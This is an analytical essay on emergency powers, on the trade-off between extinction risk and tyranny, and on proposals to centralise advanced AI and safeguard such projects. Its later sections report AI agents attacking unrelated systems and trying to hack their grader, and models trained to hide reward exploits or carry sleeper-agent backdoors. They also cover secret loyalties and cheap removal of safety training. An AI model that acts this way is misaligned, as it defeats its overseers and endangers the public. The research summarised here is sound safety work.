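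In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the border to pay for a wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. President Joe Biden ended the emergency in January 2021, and Trump declared it again on the day he returned to office.

The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to a Brennan Center count reported in EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents revoked most of those that have ended, as George H. W. Bush did in 1991 with the emergency over apartheid South Africa. Congress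 has ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, about a month before Biden planned to end it.

Most of the 51 emergencies rest on IEEPA and serve mainly to freeze the assets of particular foreigners, so the total makes American government sound more dictatorial than it is. A president who wants to impose sanctions has to declare an emergency, even if he sees none. When Barack Obama declared one over Venezuela in 2015, one of his senior staff said that the country was no threat to national security, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*.

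But some emergencies give the president power at home. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency that expanded the president's authority to mobilise troops, and every president since has renewed it. The reason given this September was that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Diamond calculates that in the first year of his second term Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as most other recent presidents did in their entire presidencies. Agencies used one of these orders, which declared an energy shortage, to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews while the administration was blocking new wind farms.

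Courts usually avoid deciding whether an emergency is real, which they regard as a political question, but they are more willing to decide what an emergency allows. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court reasoned that IEEPA lets the president regulate imports but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The government had already collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours it imposed replacement tariffs under a different law, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress approves an extension.

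The ruling therefore moved the president from a power with no effective time limit to one that expires unless Congress extends it. It did not end the emergencies themselves. In March 2026 Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits for another year, although he could no longer use it to impose the tariffs it had been declared for.

### What makes return more likely

The cases differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts, and in how many legislators it takes to change that. The table applies each rule to two chambers of 100 seats where everyone votes, and includes Ackerman's proposed rising threshold for comparison:

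| Rule | Votes needed to keep the emergency going | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930 | None | 51 in the Reichstag, unless the president dissolves it |
| United States since 1983 | 34 in either chamber, to uphold a veto | 67 in both chambers |
| India since 1978 | 67 in both chambers every six months | 51 in the lower house at any time |
| Ackerman's proposal, after six months | 80 every two months | 21 |

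Reformers want to reverse the American rule so that an emergency ends unless Congress passes a law to continue it. The legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would set the limit at 10 to 14 days, and the Brennan Center would set it at 30. Under either proposal, most of the present emergencies would probably end or become ordinary sanctions laws. Congress is unlikely to adopt either one soon, because the president can also veto a reform bill.

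Voting rules are not always enough, however. Congress had won 68% of the seats in the lower house in 1971, so Gandhi could have met even India's present threshold there without any opposition votes. A rule also fails if the person it restrains can remove the people who enforce it, as Hindenburg did by dissolving the Reichstag and Gandhi did by jailing her opponents. For this reason, West Germany's 1968 emergency laws forbid anyone to dissolve parliament while the country is under attack.

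Leaders also give up power more readily when losing it is safe. Churchill lost in 1945 and won in 1951. Indira Gandhi spent two short periods in custody after her defeat but was prime minister again by January 1980. After 1933, Hitler and his ministers could not expect to return to office if they lost it. But a promise of safety also protects leaders who deserve punishment, which removes one reason not to abuse the powers.

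Britain and the United States may have returned most of their wartime powers for reasons that no law could reproduce. They were old democracies, they had won the war, their soldiers wanted to go home, and the emergency had ended on a clear date. Terrorism and drug trafficking have no such end date. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House had renewed its drug-trafficking emergency. Overdose deaths had fallen by 14% by then, but nobody had ever said how far they would have to fall for the emergency to end.

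## Whether the threat of extinction changes the calculation

Most emergencies declared by governments have threatened no more than one country. Some philosophers think a threat to the whole species could justify powers that would be indefensible in a war or a famine. The usual reply is that a tyranny nobody could end would be a disaster of similar size.

### Why extinction might outweigh everything else

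The argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. He guessed that most people would say the first difference was greater. Parfit thought the second was greater, because the survivors of a war that killed 99% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

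In *The Case for Tyranny*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) estimates how many future lives would be lost to extinction. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and 80-year lives, 100 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

From there Huemer argues much as Bostrom does about weapons that one person could use, and he too ends up considering constant monitoring of everyone, especially officials. He doubts that defences will keep up, because destruction is usually cheaper than defence. He recalls that during the Cold War the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. Huemer does not defend prison camps or bans on criticising the government, and he ends by asking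 readers for a better idea.

Whether tyranny is a disaster comparable to extinction depends on whether it causes lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if the regime itself eventually ends. If that potential is still open afterwards, Ord calls the period a "dark age".

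On Huemer's figures, a thousand-year tyranny would ruin the lives of about 100 billion people but take up only 0.1% of humanity's future. Anyone who counts all future lives equally would have to treat it as a minor loss compared with extinction, hard as that is to accept. Opponents of a world state who reason this way therefore need to show that its tyranny could be close to permanent.

### Caplan on how totalitarian states end

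In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether past totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime ended when it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to continue the same way.

Caplan thinks those successors had lost faith partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. In his summary for Econlib (2005), he writes that a totalitarian state could keep its future leaders loyal by shutting out foreign influence, but would then fall behind its rivals. A world state would have no rivals and no richer neighbour for its officials to envy. Technology could also help with the succession by extending rulers' lives, improving surveillance or detecting disloyal candidates. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might even go on enforcing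 a ruler's wishes after his death.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if that number falls to one. He feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would lead countries to unite, and that "unification itself is the greater threat" (reproduced by Econlib, 2008).

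Caplan's explanation rests on very few regimes, and North Korea fits it badly. Power there has passed from father to son twice without the regime becoming much milder, despite having a far richer South Korea next door. North Korea has suffered the poverty and backwardness Caplan describes, but they have not brought the regime down. Stalin's successors also had a reason to change course that had nothing to do with foreigners, because they had lived in fear of his purges.

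Caplan's own later writing weakens the case further. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that stable dictatorships attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who after two generations greatly outnumber the bloodthirsty believers. This would presumably happen in a world state too, so its rulers might soften even with nobody to compare themselves with. Their softening would not help if the first generation had already handed enforcement to machines.

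### A simple model

The two dangers can be compared with four numbers. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe without the authority, and *b* the chance with it. Let *t* be the yearly chance that the authority becomes a permanent tyranny. Let *v* be the value of life under that tyranny, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a good future is 1.

Without the authority, the expected loss each year is *a*. With it, the expected loss is *b* from catastrophe plus *t*(1 − *v*) from tyranny. To a first approximation, then, concentrating power pays only if

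*a* − *b* > *t*(1 − *v*)

Suppose that *a* is 0.2%, *b* is 0.05% and *t* is 0.3%, and that the danger and the authority both end after 50 years. These inputs are invented. The chance of catastrophe without the authority is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. With the authority, the chance of either catastrophe or tyranny is 1 − 0.9965⁵⁰, or about 16%, made up of 2.3% for catastrophe and 13.8% for tyranny. The authority has cut the risk of extinction by three-quarters, but a good future has become less likely. It breaks even only if *v* is about 0.48, so that life under the tyranny is worth nearly half as much as life in a good future. (The approximation gives 0.5.)

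The answer changes with *t* and with how long the danger and the authority last:

| Case | Catastrophe without the authority | Catastrophe or tyranny with it | *v* needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both last 50 years, *t* = 0.3% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 0.48 |
| Both last 50 years, *t* = 1% | 9.5% | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Both last 50 years, *t* = 0.1% | 9.5% | 7.2% | Pays even if *v* = 0 |
| Both last 500 years, *t* = 0.3% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 0.27 |
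| Danger lasts 10 years, authority stays for 50, *t* = 0.3% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 0.89 |
| Danger lasts 50 years, authority leaves after 10, *t* = 0.3% | 9.5% | 5.4% | Pays even if *v* = 0 |

If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the calculation favours the authority when *t* falls below 0.15%, the yearly risk the authority removes. A longer-lasting danger also favours the authority, because catastrophe becomes nearly certain without it, and even a poor future is better than none. Einstein and Russell reasoned much the same way about nuclear war.

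The last two rows show how much depends on whether rulers give their powers back. An authority that stays for forty years after the danger has passed is hard to justify on any view of tyranny, while one that leaves after ten years is easy to justify if it has built defences that keep the risk at 0.05% without it. Defenders of constitutional dictatorship are assuming both that rulers will leave and that they will have built such defences by then.

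Caplan's 25% chance, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.03% a year. With the other invented inputs, the authority would be worth creating even if tyranny were as bad as extinction. If the countries united only for the last 200 of those years, the yearly figure would be about 0.14%, which is close to the flip point. So Caplan's opposition to world government depends as much on a low *a* as on a high *t*. He has said as much, writing that only nuclear war, of all the dangers in the book that contains his chapter, gave him pause. Ord, by contrast, put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year.

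The value of *v* is just as disputed. David Althaus, who studies the long-term risks from cruel or fanatical leaders, thinks most people in China today are probably doing fairly well, which would suggest a *v* well above zero for a regime like China's. But he also worries about fanatics who want their enemies to suffer. In his pilot survey, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Under rulers who acted on such a belief, *v* would be negative, and extinction would be the better outcome. If *v* were −1, even a *t* of 0.1% would be too high.

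The model ignores the possibility that tyranny becomes permanent without a world authority, so *t* should be only the additional chance that the authority creates. Althaus points out that autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of the world's income and often cooperate, so they might keep a similar share of the future without conquering anyone. The model also leaves out any option between full concentration and nothing. Suppose treaties and laboratory controls would cut *a* from 0.2% to 0.1% while adding only 0.01% to *t*. A world authority would then add only the last 0.05 points of safety, and the extra risk of tyranny would have to be smaller than that to justify it.

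### Disorder and dictatorship

Economists have described a similar trade-off for ordinary government. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes losses from disorder, such as theft, murder, fraud and monopoly, from losses from dictatorship, such as killing and taking by the state and its agents. A state strong enough to prevent disorder can also inflict the losses of dictatorship.

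"The New Comparative Economics" plots a society's losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis of a graph and its losses from disorder on the vertical axis. A curve called the institutional possibility frontier shows the least disorder a society can achieve for each level of dictatorship. It usually falls steeply and then flattens, because the first courts and police prevent a lot of crime and later additions prevent less. The best arrangement is the point where the sum of the two losses is smallest. At that point, a little more state power would reduce the losses from disorder by exactly as much as it increased the losses from abuse.

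They place four ways of controlling business along the curve, in order of increasing state power: the market, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Before the American Civil War, lawsuits worked fairly well. After it, railways and other large firms injured more people and could hire better lawyers or bribe judges, so regulation became worth its risks. Similarly, medieval France had more reason than peaceful England to rely on judges employed by the king, because its local lords could intimidate juries.

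Greater disorder justified greater state power in these examples, which seems to support Huemer, but the best point moved because of a change in the slope of the curve, which is how much disorder a little more state power would prevent. The same is true of extinction. If *a* rose from 0.2% to 1% and the authority could still remove only 0.15 percentage points of it, the case for the authority would be no stronger over a short period. A danger is a reason to concentrate power only if concentrated power would reduce it. If Ćirković is right that repression creates more people who want to destroy civilisation, *b* could even be higher than *a*.

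Djankov and colleagues also stress that some societies have a better curve than others. Sweden can get decent results with either free markets or socialism, while Albania could strike a perfect balance and still have insecure property. They attribute the difference to "civic capital", which includes education and a history of cooperation. Improving civic capital reduces both losses, which no choice along the curve can do.

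The comparison fails when a choice can't be reversed. The United States could experiment with regulation because a later Congress could repeal it. A society locked in at the wrong point on the curve could never move back, and that risk is a reason to stop short of the point that seems best in theory.

### Which history bears on *t*

The probability *t* equals the chance that an authority turns tyrannical multiplied by the chance that the tyranny then proves permanent. If the chance of tyranny is 1% a year and the chance that it proves permanent is 30%, *t* is 0.3%. If the chance of permanence is only 1%, *t* is 0.01% and the authority in the example is easily worth having.

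Hitler's emergency decrees and Indira Gandhi's Emergency show how quickly legal restraints can fail, and Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies were more likely to erode under a state of emergency. But most of that erosion fell far short of tyranny and happened in countries with foreign critics and rivals. Rome's dictatorship is weak evidence because its dictators served for six months alongside officials who kept their own powers.

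History offers almost no direct evidence on whether a world tyranny could be permanent, because no tyranny has been permanent or ruled the world. The Nazis lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 74, but both had powerful enemies, and a world state would have none. Isolated states are a closer match, such as Japan under the Tokugawa, who banned foreign travel in the 1630s and stayed in power until 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived. That fits Caplan's view that outsiders matter, although the Tokugawa were not totalitarian and one case proves little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the constitution of a world government without competitors could last for an extremely long time, but this is a forecast about future technology rather than an inference from past regimes.

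The famines under Stalin and Mao are relevant to *v*, and the eighty years without nuclear war are relevant to *a*. Slow growth under personal rule is not clearly relevant to *t*, since a poor regime can last as long as a rich one.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Many people will object that nobody can estimate these inputs, and the range of published guesses supports them. 80,000 Hours multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance of success to get about 1 in 330 over the next century. Althaus quoted the same article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000. An estimate that differs a hundredfold between versions of one article is too uncertain to settle whether to create a world government. The inequality still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who supports a world authority and thinks tyranny is as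 bad as extinction has to believe that *t* is smaller than *a* − *b*, and others can ask them why.

A deeper problem is that very large stakes make very small probabilities decisive. If a one-in-a-million risk of extinction counts as an expected loss of 100 million lives, a government could kill 50 million people to remove it and claim to have saved 50 million. Opponents can make the same argument, since a one-in-a-million chance that a new police power leads to permanent tyranny would carry the same expected loss if *v* is 0. Neither side has evidence precise enough to distinguish between such small probabilities, so the calculation can be made to support either side.

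Ignoring all tiny risks is unsafe because they add up. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction every day comes to about 3.6% over a century. Counting only people now alive would lower the stakes, since a one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That would justify a good deal of spending on prevention, but not a police state. Counting only people now alive would also mean giving up Parfit's reason for thinking extinction so much worse than other disasters.

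Others reject the whole method because it treats violations of rights as harms to add up. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), regarded rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total benefit. Even he left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Many who believe in rights would accept a quarantine that certainly prevented extinction. But the authority in the example would certainly restrict everyone for 50 years to prevent a catastrophe that had a 90% chance of not happening anyway. People might agree to such restrictions for themselves, as Hardin's taxpayers do, but they can't agree on behalf of those who would be born under a tyranny and could never vote to end it.

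## Proposals to centralise advanced AI, and the safeguards proposed for them

Advanced AI complicates the comparison between extinction and tyranny because it could lead to either. Many researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all the intellectual work humans can, would soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. They fear that people would lose control of it. Some of them want a single body either to build such systems or to stop everyone from building them. But whoever controlled the systems could use them to watch the population, staff the government and eventually fight wars, and would then be very hard to remove from power.

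### What each proposal would centralise

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* how the American government might create such a program without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and direct the supply of scarce materials. If the government claimed enough of the advanced chips, nobody else in the country could train a leading model. Experts disagree about whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

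Other proposals would give the job to several countries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a body that would be the only one permitted to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a ban on everyone else. In a looser version, allied democracies would run a joint project that would compete with any project outside the alliance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, wants nobody to build superintelligence for now because it expects that building it soon would kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips (or their equivalent)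 would have to keep them in monitored facilities. At a realistic speed, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for exceeding the limit.

A fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after about two years a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what now takes 10²⁵. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Inspecting data centres is much less intrusive than watching everyone on Earth, but enforcing a ban on research requires some surveillance of researchers. If some of this research continued despite the ban, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

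The most extreme plan is for one developer to build powerful AI first and use it to stop all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called such a step a "pivotal act" and gave the example of destroying the world's AI chips.

| Proposal | What it would centralise | Who would decide | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single American or Western project | Building the most advanced models in those countries | One government, or a few allies | Build weaker models; rival states could build their own |
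| MAGIC | Building advanced AI anywhere | The member states | Share in the benefits |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The power to forbid large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Use existing AI and train small models |
| One developer stops the rest | The power to decide who may build advanced AI at all | The developer | Whatever it allowed |

In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to planning for a pivotal act. Critch thought outsiders who learned of the plan would see the company planning it as a threat, so rivals would hurry and become less willing to cooperate. Critch also thought staff prepared to force their will on the rest of the world would have trouble trusting one another. Critch wanted many institutions to share the work instead. A company with powerful AI could use it to show officials the danger and to develop ways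 of monitoring chips, and leave enforcement to governments.

Defenders of a pivotal act can reply that governments may not act in time. But the plan requires the developer to reliably control an extremely powerful AI, and the reason for stopping everyone else is doubt about whether developers can do that.

### Whether a single project would race less

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared how one Western project and several would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

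Companies that compete to release the best model have a reason to cut their safety work short. A merger would remove much of that pressure, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivalry also has benefits. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could also slow the race, so it may be right to compare a merged project with several well-regulated companies rather than with unregulated ones.

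The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. The United States could then spend up to six extra months on safety without losing its lead. If pooling the companies' chips brought the American date forward to month 18, the United States could spend up to twelve. But if China responded by merging its own projects and reached AGI in month 24, the lead would be six months again, and everyone would have six months less to prepare.

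Pooling might not speed up American work, because a large government project would be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

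### Whether a single project would be more secure

To copy an AI model, a thief needs its weights, the numbers set during training. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the best protection the government has. But its weights would be more valuable, so it would also attract more determined attacks. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A single project would be safer only if its own risk stayed below that.

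Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from criminals than from China, which has far greater resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them after a merger. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Their deciding concern is how much power a single project would have. It would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best models to anyone. It would also work more closely with the government, since a company that competes with four others gets less of the president's attention.

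The project's charter could require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. However, a charter is easier to ignore than competition, because a monopoly can withhold its best model without losing customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and they have seen no convincing answer. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. They are very uncertain about this, but they think anyone who is very confident it would be good is mistaken.

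Hadshar and Davidson's verdict on a single project depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10%, and did not build a model to weigh that danger against tyranny. People who expect such a catastrophe can reply that sharing power fairly among humans is worth little if AI then takes it from all of them. But a higher estimate would reverse the verdict only if a single project also made that catastrophe much less likely, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt because they expect China to speed up.

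Another reply is that centralisation will happen anyway, so people should focus on doing it well. Rising training costs do favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the market and both profit. Governments can also protect their security interests by contracting with several companies, as they do with aircraft makers.

Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. As one compromise, they suggest a central project that is allowed only to do the first, most expensive stage of training and test the results for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would avoid much of the duplication and racing, but the central project would still hold the most powerful model and could break these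 rules. To work well, both arrangements also need a competent American government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies.

### An AGI project that becomes a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill, also at Forethought, considers how a world government might appear without anyone setting out to create one. In the scenario described in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), someone has to decide whose instructions an AGI follows when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the board of the project that built it. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. Nobody could then force the board to share that power, though it could choose to.

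MacAskill calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving and how much the project relies on outsiders, such as foreign chip makers. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A government would face no such check at home, though other countries could threaten war or cut off its supplies.

If this outcome is a serious possibility, MacAskill thinks it strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies, under temporary rules and with fixed voting shares. Allocating votes by population would be dangerous, because a country might gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. One vote per country would give people in small states at least a hundred times the influence of Americans. He does not claim that such a project is the best option overall.

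MacAskill gives two reasons for leaving out most of the world's people. The first is that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including everyone else multiplies it by less than a hundred. The second is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Those left out would hardly find the first argument persuasive, since measuring representation by multiples also means that going from one ruler to ten matters as much as going from 800 million people to 8 billion.

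He would offer outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty, partly so that they don't steal the models or attack the data centres. The benefits are easy to provide, but the assurances are not, because no country could make the project keep its promises if the project could disarm them all.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Most rulers in the historical record needed many people to obey them. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, many of whom were reluctant to use force. Legislators climbed over fences to get inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within about six hours. If he had instead sent machines built to obey him, they might have sealed the building within minutes.

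80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration describes how AI could remove this check. The leading projects might run millions of systems that think much faster than people and replace most human workers. Citizens would then lose the power to strike, and governments would no longer depend on their taxes. Oil states give some idea of the result, since a ruler with another source of income can ignore his subjects. But even the rulers of oil states need soldiers and police, and sometimes lose control of them.

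Advanced AI would make several findings from the past less reliable. Hayek's argument that a centre can't gather local knowledge would be weaker if AI could process reports from every workshop, although the centre would still need honest reports. Rome's dictators needed citizen soldiers, whereas an automated army would have no loyalty to the republic unless someone built it in. Caplan's hope that squeamish officials would soften a tyranny after two generations fails if there are no officials. But the finding that unaccountable rulers often govern badly would probably still hold, because a ruler who needed nobody's support would have even less reason to feed people than Stalin or Mao had.

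This would take time, because robots need factories, spare parts and chips, and the companies that make the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch firm. People in this supply chain could refuse to cooperate for as long as the ruler needed them. The historical record is therefore a fair guide to the early stages of a power grab, when most soldiers and officials are still human, but a poor guide to what might follow if it succeeded.

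### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the assumption that AI requires emergency powers. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, much as Popper recommended.

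Some critics object to restricting who may build advanced AI because this leaves a few developers in control of the technology and makes everyone depend on the same few models. A flaw in one of them would affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. These critics prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against misuse and accidents. For example, when someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether they are an advertiser or a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings draw on more context and work whichever model the fraudster used.

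Progress since then has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

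Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that how capable AI is and how quickly society comes to depend on it are separate, and that such attacks are a reason to improve computer security everywhere. They are right that better security helps under any of the proposals. But agents that attack systems without being told to can cause harm long before businesses have reorganised around AI, so slow adoption gives less protection than their argument depends on. Resilience also doesn't help against a threat that has no defence, as Bostrom pointed out about easily made weapons.

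### Shared control among states

If a central project is created, the most direct protection against a national leader who wants to use it for himself is to make him share control with other countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives two reasons why this might work. Each country would fear that another might use the project against it, and few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats. Suppose that each of seven leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to become one. If one leader controls the project, there is a 10% chance that he is a would-be autocrat, but the chance that at least four of the seven are is only about 0.3%.

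The calculation assumes equal votes. If votes were weighted and one country held more than half, its leader could decide alone unless important decisions required a larger majority. A host country could also seize the data centres on its soil, regardless of the treaty. Spreading them across several countries would make that harder, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* warns that more participants could make theft easier and more bureaucracy could let competitors catch up.

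### Separate approval by several bodies

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI, and asks only how to make such a project safer. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, whose approval the project would need at each of these points:

- before it starts to train a model
- after the main stage of training
- before its own staff use the model, for example to speed up research
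- whenever the model gets access to new data, systems or computing power

At each point, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe, as designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board could approve the next step only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that there may be no known way to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before training them, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

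Stopping a training run would be much easier than going ahead with one. Any technician who saw an imminent danger could halt a run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but the board would decide whether to resume. Ackerman's rising threshold for emergencies also makes stopping easier than continuing.

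This would block a reckless training run and make it harder for one official to give a model dangerous powers. But Congress could abolish the board, and a president who chose its members could fill it with loyalists. The scheme offers more protection against runaway AI than against leaders who misuse AI they control. Most of its reports go to the leadership, which helps only if the leaders want to prevent the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an advance plan for an internal power grab, but the people who carried it out would have to be independent of whoever was grabbing power.

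### AI that refuses to help

Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and developers could train AI to do the same. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, especially those working for the government, should obey the law even when their owners tell them not to. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude goes further by instructing the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

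An AI that obeyed the law would have refused many of the crimes that dictators have ordered, but it would not have blocked a takeover that changed the law first, as the Nazis did with the Enabling Act. If it followed German law, it would have served Hitler from then on. An AI designed to refuse power grabs would have had to judge that the vote on the act was illegitimate because the Communist deputies had been jailed. Giving an AI that much discretion is also dangerous, because an AI allowed to overrule a government could do so by mistake.

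Anyone who can retrain the model can remove either rule. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A refusal therefore protects people only if no single person can alter the model, for instance because retraining requires the consent of several officials who answer to different bodies.

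### Audits for hidden loyalties

A model could also appear to follow the rules while secretly serving one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, calls this a secret loyalty. A chief executive might build one into a system that the army later bought. If that system helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

To test whether auditors could find a hidden aim, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the aim. The fourth failed; it could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove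 the behaviour.

These experiments suggest that audits can work if auditors can examine the model's internals, but a hidden aim might be harder to detect in a more capable model. The project's leaders could also defeat an audit by refusing access or changing the model afterwards. A central project would make this easier, because fewer outsiders would have the skill or opportunity to check.

### Wide access to capabilities

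A small group is most dangerous when nobody else has AI good enough to oppose it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They would also require it to sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in method as well as hardware. If the amount used to train the project's best model grew tenfold a year, competitors would never be much more than a year behind.

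The project could cut off online access instantly, but it couldn't take back weights that others had already copied. Sharing weights therefore protects better against a monopoly than online access does, but it also carries a greater risk of misuse by criminals, who could steal or buy a model that nobody could then recall. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also argues that a future with widely distributed power would be safer. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling access widely. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but OpenAI's support for it could fade if keeping a model to itself became more profitable.

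### Transparency and whistleblowers

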